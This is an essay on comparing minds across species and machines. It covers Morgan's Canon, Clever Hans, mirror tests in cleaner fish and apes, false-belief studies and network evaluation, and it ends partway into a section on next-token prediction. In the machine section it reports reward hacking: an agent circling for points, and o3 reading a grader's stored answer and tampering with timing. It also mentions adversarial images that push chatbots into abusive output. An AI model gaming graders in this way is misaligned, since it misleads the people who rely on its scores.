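The most famous case of people overestimating an animal's intelligence came about ten years after the Canon. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, had spent years teaching his horse, Hans, to do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was not there. In 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of trickery.

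Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner did not, for instance after holding up a number card without looking at it. Hans also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that people unknowingly made slight movements, leaning forward as the tapping began and raising their heads when it reached the right number. He could start and stop the tapping without asking anything by making these movements on purpose. He also took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping out numbers that other people had in mind, and most of them gave him the same signals.

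The tapping was compatible with both arithmetic and sensitivity to movement until Pfungst's controls ruled out arithmetic. Psychologists often tell this story in support of the Canon, but a researcher with no preference for lower explanations would have reached the same conclusion from those controls.

Studies of people sometimes need the same control. In the early 1990s, many teachers believed that children with severe autism could type sentences if an adult supported their hand. When researchers showed the child and the adult different pictures, the typed word matched the adult's picture.

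### What could justify a default

Researchers differ over what to do when a higher and a lower psychological process could both explain an animal's behaviour. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick distinguishes a "Conservative" version of the rule, which tells researchers to conclude that the lower process is at work, from a "Restraining" version, which tells them only to withhold belief in the higher one. Morgan did both at different times. Some behaviourists, who wanted a psychology without mental states, read the Canon as a ban on mental explanations of animal behaviour. Others may treat it only as a warning for students. These differences help explain why Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls it perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of the field. Morgan himself was quite willing to be impressed by animals, and *Morgan's ghosts* (2025)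 reports that he later marvelled at a wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

In practice the Canon has often served as a default. Since Morgan, according to Radick (2000), researchers have presumed that animals lack reason until someone shows otherwise. Many justify this presumption by Ockham's razor, the general preference for simpler theories. But an explanation can be simple in several respects. Associative learning is a less sophisticated process than reasoning, yet if an animal solves a new problem at once, the associative explanation may have to assume many past experiences that nobody recorded. It can also be simpler to explain an animal's behaviour in the same way as similar behaviour in a person. Morgan granted this and denied that simplicity was a test of truth. He pointed out that a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion.

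Morgan's own argument came from evolution. He expected natural selection to develop each faculty to suit a species' way of life, so that a dog might surpass people in one faculty, fall short in a second and lack a third. He concluded that we should not assume an animal has a higher faculty without good reason. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that all animals must have every human faculty in some reduced form. But it shows only that an animal may lack a higher faculty, which is a reason to keep an open mind rather than to conclude that the animal lacks it.

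Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find a better argument in Morgan than most philosophers have. It rests on two assumptions: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces some behaviour, that behaviour cannot be the new advantage, so it is no evidence that the higher faculty evolved. This reasoning is good but limited, because a faculty that evolved for one purpose can serve others. If apes had evolved reasoning to deal with rivals, they might also use it to open boxes they could have opened by trial and error.

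Another defence holds that lower processes are more common. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth points out that we know basic forms of learning to be widespread among animals, so they are a better first guess than a rare process. Fitzpatrick accepts this for some species, since a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts. He denies that the argument supports a rule for all animals, because a capacity that is rare in nature is less surprising in a close relative of a species that has it. He also cites the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who argues that traditional models of associative learning fail to explain even the standard conditioning experiments. Researchers who accept associative explanations by default may never discover this.

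Some defenders appeal instead to the harm that mistakes do. A false claim of animal reasoning can mislead a whole field for years, as claims about Clever Hans nearly did. But missing a real ability does harm too. Fitzpatrick's example is Karl von Frisch, who spent decades gathering evidence that honeybees use dances to tell one another where food is. For much of that time, there was a simpler explanation, that bees followed the scent of returning foragers. Had von Frisch accepted it, he might never have discovered the dance. In any case, the harm a mistake could do is relevant to deciding how to act on a conclusion, such as whether to publish it or change the rules for keeping an animal, but it does not make the conclusion more or less likely to be true.

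The last common defence is that people need a corrective for anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting non-humans with human traits that they lack. The finding that people see motives in moving shapes suggests that the habit is real. But researchers can also make the opposite mistake, and Fitzpatrick argues that they did for much of the twentieth century, when many assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Correcting for a bias also requires some estimate of its size. Once an experimenter has ruled out cues and earlier training, lowering the estimate of an animal's abilities again because people tend to anthropomorphise corrects for the same mistake twice.

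### Shared ancestry and the null hypothesis

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to recognise traits that people and animals may share. His main argument concerns related species. Suppose that chimpanzees comfort a companion who has lost a fight, as people do, and that people do it out of sympathy. If sympathy evolved in a common ancestor, one evolutionary change explains both. If chimpanzees do it through an unrelated mechanism, the same behaviour had to evolve twice. Elliott Sober makes the same point about counting changes, and in this case the explanation that requires fewer changes is the "higher" one, sympathy.

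Counting evolutionary changes does not always favour the explanation from shared ancestry. The common ancestor may already have comforted its companions through some simpler mechanism, and sympathy may have evolved later, only in the human line. That also requires a single change, so the two explanations tie. Shared ancestry is therefore most persuasive for behaviour that more distant relatives lack. It helps very little with crows, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 300 million years ago.

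Fitzpatrick himself proposes having no default, a position he calls Evidentialism. Researchers should endorse an explanation only when the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether higher or lower. Evidence includes facts about a species' brain, way of life and relatives, as well as its behaviour in the test. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it leaves open how to design experiments, which usually start from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data make it hard to believe.

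In a test with two cups, the null hypothesis is usually that the animal picks at random. If it finds the food 19 times out of 20, random choice is no longer believable, but reasoning and association both remain possible. Researchers who then make association the null hypothesis are favouring it without support from the statistics. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued in 2014 that nothing in statistical testing requires a bias against animal minds. The bias enters when researchers choose the null hypothesis, or decide that wrongly crediting an animal with a mental ability is worse than wrongly denying it one. Irina Mikhalevich has proposed that they keep the statistics but use the hypothesis with the best existing evidence as the null, instead of the simplest one. That might still be association for an insect, but sometimes the more sophisticated process for a chimpanzee.

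### In defence of killjoys

Shettleworth defends lower explanations without relying on a low opinion of animals. In a 2010 article she complained that many people find such explanations disappointing and call them "killjoy", although biologists are delighted when simple rules produce something as complex as an ant colony. Psychologists also keep finding that simple and unconscious processes guide much of what people do. If they are right, showing that an animal relies on such a process can reveal something it has in common with us.

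An experiment with pigeons shows that a lower process, learning through training, can produce behaviour that looks like insight. In the 1980s Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach and left the box elsewhere, the birds looked back and forth, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Observers had taken a very similar and famous feat by chimpanzees as a sign of insight, and someone who didn't know about the pigeons' training would probably have interpreted their behaviour the same way.

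Cecilia Heyes, another psychologist, defends associative learning in a 2012 article without defending the Canon. She warns against ignoring association as a possible cause of complex behaviour, and equally against assuming that an associative explanation is always better than a more cognitive one. She argues that both kinds of explanation must be detailed enough to predict different results, and that researchers must then test those predictions. This is the strongest position open to a defender of killjoy explanations, and it is very close to Fitzpatrick's. The remaining dispute is mostly about which kind of explanation to investigate first, and association is often a sensible choice because it is widespread and easy to overlook.

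### An inflated picture of people

The arguments above concern how to judge the animal, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner examines the human side of the comparison in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). He coined "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging non-humans against an exaggerated idea of what people typically do. A researcher can apply the Canon perfectly and still make this mistake by setting the standard too high.

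Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Both sides agree that chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what a rival can see, but have largely failed in tasks that require cooperation. Supporters count the success as a limited theory of mind, while sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli require abstract reasoning about mental states across many situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that even people do not rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other. Buckner concludes that the sceptics have defined theory of mind by the best human performance.

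A sceptic can reasonably reply that people can have the ability even if they seldom use it, and that the question is whether chimpanzees have it at all. Because this reply is about competence, the sceptic must look for the chimpanzee's best performance too, under conditions as favourable as those people get. Researchers have often failed to provide such conditions. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, describes comparisons in which children sat on the lap of someone they knew and dealt with other humans, while chimpanzees faced strangers of another species from behind Plexiglas.

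As a remedy, Buckner revives David Hume's principle that a hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers explained ordinary thinking by reasoning too refined for children and most adults. Under his principle, a researcher who explains a chimpanzee's success by sensitivity to posture and gaze has to ask how much of the human success has the same cause.

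### One result, two verdicts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when two subjects with the same result deserve different verdicts. Suppose that a four-year-old child and a crow have each practised on three boxes with different latches. Each then gets a fourth box with a new latch and opens it at the first attempt. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the subject worked out how the latch holds the lid, $A$ the hypothesis that it repeated movements that had opened earlier boxes, and $E$ the successful attempt. If these are the only two possibilities, then

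$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses after the test. On the right, the first fraction is the prior odds, which compare them before the test, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $R$ predicted the result than $A$ did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subject who reasons opens the new latch at once with probability 0.8, and one who repeats old movements does so with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4 for both the child and the crow.

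| Subject | Prior odds of reasoning | Odds after one success | Probability of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 3 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Crow | 1 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Crow, as judged by a determined sceptic | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 250 | 0.4% |

A researcher who accepts an explanation once it is 90 per cent probable would accept that the child reasoned and withhold judgement on the crow. This is sound if the priors come from evidence, for example that children of this age can say why a lid is stuck, and that earlier crows solved some such problems and failed others. If the crow opens two more new latches, and each is an independent test with the same likelihood ratio, the odds that it reasons rise to 64 to 3, or about 96 per cent. The crow has to pass three tests where the child passes one, but this is not a double standard, because a success counts equally for both and the researcher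 requires the same confidence for both.

The determined sceptic needs a reason for starting at 1 to 1,000. "Crows are only animals" assumes the answer, since the question is whether an animal can do this. The possible lower explanations for crows' earlier successes don't justify the low odds either if the sceptic preferred them only because crows were unlikely to reason, since that argument is circular. Enough successes would still persuade a sceptic who updates honestly, since five would bring the odds to about even, but no number would persuade one who starts at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

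The likelihood ratio can also differ between subjects. If the crow had already practised on a latch like the new one, its success would be as likely if it were repeating old movements as if it were reasoning. The ratio would fall to 1, and the result would not favour either explanation. A critic who raises this possibility should check the crow's training records and ask whether the child has the same latch on a cupboard at home.

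## The same test result read differently in humans, animals and machines

If a child and a crow open the same latch, researchers can fairly draw different conclusions about them if they already knew different things about each. In real experiments, researchers also often test children and animals under different conditions, and may attribute a child's failure to shyness but an animal's to lack of ability. Judging such cases requires distinguishing performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity that the test is meant to reveal.

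### What a failure shows

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance for language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

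Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they don't expect the toys to fall. Psychologists therefore test babies' expectations with puppet shows, and babies stare measurably longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when such obstacles do not decide the result. A fair comparison sometimes requires different materials for different subjects. Researchers studying how rats, children and adults learn from rewards give the rats water, the children stickers and the adults money.

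Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing, because if the obstacle alone caused the failure, the subject should succeed once it is gone. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers in the 1970s therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

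### A mark seen in a mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first mirror test of an animal in 1970. He gave four young chimpanzees ten days with a mirror. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but within a few days they were using it to look at parts of themselves they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put an odourless red dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. After waking, they hardly touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, then touched them repeatedly. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks for the half hour he watched, and so did the monkeys he tested. He later took success on the test as evidence of self-awareness, and even of an ability to think about other minds and death.

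Cecilia Heyes offered a lower explanation in 1994, that chimpanzees coming round from an anaesthetic may touch their faces more as they become more alert, with or without a mirror. Daniel Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues replied in 1997 that chimpanzees touch the marked places more than unmarked ones. Another lower explanation is harder to exclude. An animal might notice that the image moves when it does, and use this match to find the mark, without having any idea of itself beyond its moving body. The psychologist Alain Morin still held in 2022 that the mirror test had not ruled this out for any animal, including chimpanzees.

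The dispute became sharper when Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, reported success in the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about six centimetres long that eats parasites off other fish. The researchers injected a small brown spot, resembling a parasite, under the skin of the throat of four fish. A fish cannot touch its throat, but it can scrape it on the bottom of the tank. None of the four did so when they had no mark, when they had a transparent one, or when the mark was brown but a sheet covered the mirror. With the mirror uncovered, three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all. (One of the three, fish 4, is missing from the paper's own list of fish that had first gone through the usual stages of getting to know a mirror.)

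Kohda and colleagues concluded that the fish had passed, but declined to call them self-aware. They argued that nobody should then treat the same result as proof of self-awareness in a chimpanzee, because interpreting it differently by species would be "taxonomically chauvinistic". They are right that the result itself should carry the same weight for both species, but other evidence about one species can still justify different conclusions.

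Frans de Waal supplied such evidence in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), a response that the journal published alongside the study. He describes chimpanzees that use his sunglasses as a mirror, opening their mouths wide and feeling their teeth while they watch. He has never seen a monkey do anything similar. His main objection to the fish experiment is that an injected mark might itch or hurt. The test with a transparent mark showed that feeling the mark was not enough to cause scraping, but it did not show that seeing the mark was enough. Macaques fail the test with a painted mark, yet they will use a mirror to groom around an implant in their heads, which they can both see and feel. De Waal concludes that the fish were performing like monkeys.

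De Waal, who coined "anthropodenial", was sceptical here, but he was not applying a double standard. He had made the same objection about the macaques, and an experiment could answer it. His other objection was weaker. He complained that scraping is a fixed habit of many fish, and that the best evidence would be behaviour never seen without a mirror. But chimpanzees also touch their faces when there is no mirror. Their touching counted as evidence in the test because it depended on the mirror, as the fish's scraping did.

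In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tested the objection that the fish scrape because the mark irritates them. When they injected the mark deeper, fish scraped their throats about equally often with and without a mirror, so an irritating mark causes scraping even without a mirror. With the normal, shallow mark, all 14 new fish scraped, but only when the mirror was present. Six fish that could see another marked fish through glass did not scrape. Blue and green marks had no effect, presumably because they do not look like parasites.

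Five of nine fish that had never seen a mirror scraped within two hours, although by Gallup's reasoning such animals should not pass straight away. Kohda and colleagues foresaw that sceptics would use this against them. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, six of nine, and presents it as proof that the fish recognise themselves quickly, as human adults new to mirrors do. Inexperienced fish cannot test a theory that gains support whether they pass or fail. The order of events is more useful evidence, because each fish that scraped began only after it had finished a phase of unusual movements in front of the mirror, as if checking whether the image moved with it.

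The best reply to the explanation that fish pass the mirror test by matching the reflection's movements to their own uses photographs, which do not move. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports that fish without mirror experience attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even on a stranger's body, but still attacked a stranger's face on their own body. The face in the mirror may merely have become familiar, but familiarity less easily explains why fish scraped their own throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added, and did not do so after seeing one of a marked stranger. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024)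 argues that the fish also have a mental image of their own size.

In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) report that 37 of 38 fish passed the mirror test, and suggest that the early ancestors of all vertebrates were already self-aware. But the fish studies come from overlapping teams, and Gallup and James Anderson reasonably ask for positive results from different laboratories before accepting any species.

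Humans do not always pass either. About 65 per cent of infants pass by 18 months, and some never do. Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that only two of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years touched or removed the mark. Children in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru also passed much less often than children in the United States and Canada. The researchers concluded that the test means different things in different cultures, and nobody inferred that the Kenyan children lacked a sense of self.

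That conclusion about the children is surely correct, because a six-year-old can talk about herself, and we lack this independent evidence for a gorilla. But the children's results also show that the test can miss subjects who have the competence, which weakens the case against every animal that fails. Gorillas usually avoid looking at one another's faces, which may keep them from studying their own. Koko, a gorilla reared by people, passed. Only about 40 per cent of the 97 chimpanzees tested have passed, yet researchers do not usually divide chimpanzees into those with a self and those without. If Kohda and colleagues had used only blue marks, the fish would have failed too.

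Someone who explains away the Kenyan result but takes the gorillas' failure at face value is therefore applying a double standard, unless they have looked for an obstacle in both cases. Researchers do not always find one when they look. For example, when they put chocolate cream, which marmosets love, on the monkeys' faces, the monkeys tried to eat it off the mirror.

### False beliefs in apes, infants and adults

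To test whether children understand that others can be wrong, psychologists tell them a story. A boy puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. When asked where the boy will look for it, most children under four point to where the chocolate really is. Apes and infants cannot answer such a question, so researchers track their gaze instead.

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes a film of a person quarrelling with someone in a King Kong suit. The person sees King Kong hide in one of two haystacks and then leaves. King Kong slips away, and the person comes back with a stick. An ape that expects the person to act on a false belief should look at the haystack where the person last saw King Kong hide. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at that one, which could still be chance. In a second film,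 about a stolen object in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the person wrongly believed the object was, which would seldom happen by chance.

One lower explanation is that the apes had learned a rule, such as "people search where they last saw a thing", without any idea of what people believe. To test this, Kano and colleagues (2019) first let apes handle a new kind of screen, which was see-through for some and opaque for others but looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film of an actor going behind such a screen while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the opaque version expected the actor to search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about visible behaviour would have given them the same expectation.

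Heyes proposed another explanation, submentalising, in which general processes of attention and memory produce results that look like mind-reading. The apes' eyes might have followed colours, movements and places in the film. Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the actors with shapes, and the apes no longer looked more at the expected place.

Heyes applies the same reading to people as well as animals. Fifteen-month-old infants look longer when an actor reaches for a toy where she should not believe it is, and Heyes argues that they may be reacting only to a new combination of colours, shapes and movements. Adults take longer to say how many dots they see on a screen when a cartoon figure in the picture can see a different number, which some psychologists took as a sign that people automatically track what others see. In 2014, Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure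 with an arrow, and the delay remained.

The infant results have also been hard to replicate. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked towards the place where an actor with a false belief should search. In 2021 a team that included Southgate repeated the experiment in two laboratories and did not find the effect. Louisa Kulke and colleagues had already had trouble replicating several such looking experiments with adults. The ape studies used the same kind of measure, so these failures are a reason for caution about the ape results too. Anyone who accepted the looking evidence for two-year-olds in 2007 but dismissed it for apes in 2016 would have needed to justify treating the two differently.

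Developmental psychologists have been just as critical of other claims about infants. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden circle struggle up a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. Five years later, another group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to prefer the hinderer. The original study's first author responded with new experiments, but a 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

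### Apes and children under unequal conditions

A failure can also reflect how the subject grew up. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Chimpanzees and children both got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as following a pointing hand, the children got 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others.

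David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object that the two groups differed in much more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and play such games with them, while the apes had mostly grown up with other apes. The testing conditions were unequal too, as in the comparisons with laps and Plexiglas that Buckner describes. A difference in the groups' scores therefore does not show whether species, upbringing or testing conditions caused it.

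In 2011, Hopkins and colleagues tried to separate the effects of upbringing from those of species. They gave similar tasks to apes raised in close communication with people and to apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories. The first group did better, especially on communication, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-olds in the earlier study. These apes were few and atypical, but their results show that the poor social scores need not reflect what apes can learn.

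Leavens and colleagues compare the ape studies with early intelligence testing. Psychologists took low scores among immigrants and the poor as signs of inborn inferiority, although many of those tested had little schooling or barely understood the instructions. Researchers now routinely check for such factors when they compare groups of people, but they have been slower to do so with apes.

### Machines that get the human's instructions

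A similar problem arose with language models, programs trained to predict text. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", although "keys" and "cabinets" are plural. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that models did worse than chance on some nested sentences of this kind, while people did better. But the people, unlike the models, had received instructions and practice with feedback.

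The first comparison had tested trained people against unprepared models. Andrew Lampinen repeated it in 2022 with larger models and put a few worked examples before each question, which was still much less preparation than the people had been given. The models now outperformed the people, and also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

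Firestone collects similar cases from machine vision. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that labelled it a cat now labels it a dog. Critics took such "adversarial" errors as proof that networks see very differently from people. But human eyes blur fine detail. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed alterations to fool networks fitted with a model of the retina, the altered cat began to look like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance.

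In another case, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou tested people under a constraint that machines face. Networks confidently give some meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "nothing in particular". People who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered pictures, with labels that looked wrong to people, and the networks then did well on ordinary photographs. Buckner points out that networks that make adversarial errors may therefore be using real regularities that people cannot see. This makes their answers less absurd, but someone who wants to know whether there is a cat in the picture still gets the wrong answer. Newer systems have the same problem. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that altered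 images could make chatbots that accept pictures produce abusive text.

Buckner also argues that people who say networks need too much data undercount human experience. The program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. But people take in ten to twelve images a second, and the brain replays memories during sleep, so ten minutes with a new toy might give an infant tens of thousands of examples.

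The arithmetic is less favourable than it sounds, because ten minutes at that rate gives about 7,000 images, most of them nearly identical, and the rest of the total has to come from replay. Networks also go through their training pictures many times, so replay should count on both sides. For language the gap has since grown. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while recent language models train on trillions. The charge is therefore a good objection to the claim that models learn as children do, but it does not show that a trained model lacks the ability.

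The last charge is that networks "reward-hack", or find ways to score points without doing the task. One program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner points out that people do this too. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a little experience, and we blame the game's design rather than the players' intelligence. Later models still reward-hack. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it looked up the answer that the grading software had already computed and interfered with the timing. Reward-hacking of this kind takes considerable skill, so it is poor evidence that the system has learned nothing, but it is a good reason not to trust the score.

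Some differences that looked deep in 2020 have shrunk. Firestone's final example was that nine networks could not learn to tell whether two shapes are the same or different. Neither human limits nor the choice of labels could explain this, so he judged the difference to be real. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that certain newer networks, after training on large image collections, could learn the task and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of shapes. Older networks also tended to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A very large vision model that Google described in 2023 classified such pictures by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people. Firestone was probably right about the networks he discussed, but his conclusion did not extend to all networks.

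### Similarities that were tested too gently

These precautions guard against mistaking a failure for a lack of ability. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, argues that researchers constantly make the opposite mistake of taking a success as proof that a machine works as people do. Many studies show the same photographs to a network and to people, and measure how well the network's activity predicts people's answers or brain signals. But texture and shape usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the signals of a brain that relies on shape. Finding out which one a network relies on requires an experiment that separates texture from shape.

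The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had the claim been false. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, describes an experiment by Bowers's group that meets this requirement. People and networks learned to sort objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged, and both seemed to have learned the same thing. The researchers then rearranged the parts, for example by moving the upper part below the lower one. People changed their answers, but the networks did not.

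Bowers also disputes some of the evidence for Firestone's side. In 2020, Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the study with the crossword puzzle and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and it depended on which images and labels the experimenter chose. For images made by some other methods, they found no agreement. Giving people a machine's limits was a good idea, but this result seems less reliable than it looked.

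A more recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers reports that his group tested Centaur's short-term memory for digits. People can repeat about seven, but Centaur could often repeat 256. The editor of the journal that had published Centaur replied that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. But limited short-term memory is an ordinary fact about people, so a model of human memory should have the same limit. A hidden obstacle might explain why a model did worse than people, but it can't explain why Centaur did better.

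Bowers and colleagues want to keep neural networks as models of vision, and their argument is compatible with giving machines fair conditions. They ask for as much care in interpreting a machine's success as Firestone asks for in interpreting its failure. They conclude only that a network that sorts objects by their parts does not see as people do, and such a network may still recognise objects very well.

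### Rules for a fair comparison

Mitchell recommends that researchers who test machines borrow six habits from the study of animals and infants. They should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in what they study, design controls that rule out other ways of getting the right answer, vary the test, ask about mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study errors and publish negative results.

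1. **Run the sceptic's control on people too.** The arrow in place of the cartoon figure and the bounce at the bottom of the hill both changed how researchers understood human results.

2. **Give every subject comparable preparation.** This includes instructions, practice and feedback. Researchers should also report how people did on their first attempts, before practice helped them.

3. **Fit the test to the subject, and decide how before seeing the results.** A brown mark was a sensible choice for a fish that eats parasites. Trying one colour after another until an animal passes, and reporting only the last, would be a different matter.

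4. **Test the excuse for a failure.** Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave language models puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as before, and the GPT models of the time did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the new puzzles required counting positions in a list, at which those models were poor. They let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, and it then solved the puzzles about as well as people.

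5. **Check how subjects reached their correct answers.** In a set of visual puzzles, Mitchell and colleagues asked people and models to state the rule they had used. When people solved a puzzle, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. The models, which included o3, did so about 70 per cent of the time, and some of their other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours. The puzzles were a simpler version of a benchmark called ARC, on which a version of o3 scored 87.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, put a newer model at 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC, but such a score does not show which rules the model used.

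6. **Compare with people as they are.** A report that an animal or a machine failed should include the proportion of people who failed the same test under the same conditions, and should name the people tested. For the mirror test, the answer would be very different in Kenya and in Canada.

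## Whether a simple mechanism rules out a mind

People who doubt that language models think often give a short reason: a model just predicts the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This correctly describes how its answers appear on the screen. As an argument against a mind, it has three steps:

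1. A language model just predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that just predicts the next token can think.
3. Therefore, a language model does not think.

Most people state the first premise, that the model just predicts the next token, and the conclusion, that it doesn't think. They leave out the second premise, that nothing that just predicts tokens can think. The gap is easy to miss because "just" can mean two things. If it means that nothing else is true of the model, the first premise already includes the claim that the model doesn't think, and nobody who doubts the conclusion has a reason to accept it. If "just" only adds a dismissive tone, the first premise is true of how the model produces text, but the second is then a claim about every possible token predictor and needs its own argument.

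### Just neurons, just reproduction

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity because it can be described in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The inference works only if a critic also shows that a system fitting that description cannot have the capacity.

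Other critics argue that a system trained for something as simple as predicting text cannot have become anything as complex as a thinker. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by this reasoning people are "just next-child producers". They admit that the comparison is inexact. The world in which humans evolved may have been richer than the text on the internet, and competition for resources may have favoured goals that encourage thinking. But people wrote most of the training text for their own purposes, and a model that captures those purposes should predict the text better.

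Hussain and colleagues also point out that the claim about training is often out of date. Most models now go through further training on human ratings or automatically checked answers, although prediction still uses most of the data and computing power. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that a model connected to tools can use its predicted tokens to choose actions and then receive the results as new text. A critic can still object on the basis of how the model works, because it produces one token after another however it was trained.

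These parallels show that the second premise is far from obvious, but they give no positive reason to believe that a model thinks. We know that neurons can produce thought because we think, but we have no known example of a token predictor that thinks. So someone can consistently accept that neurons are enough for thought and remain unsure whether predicting tokens is.

### A mechanism that does count against a mind

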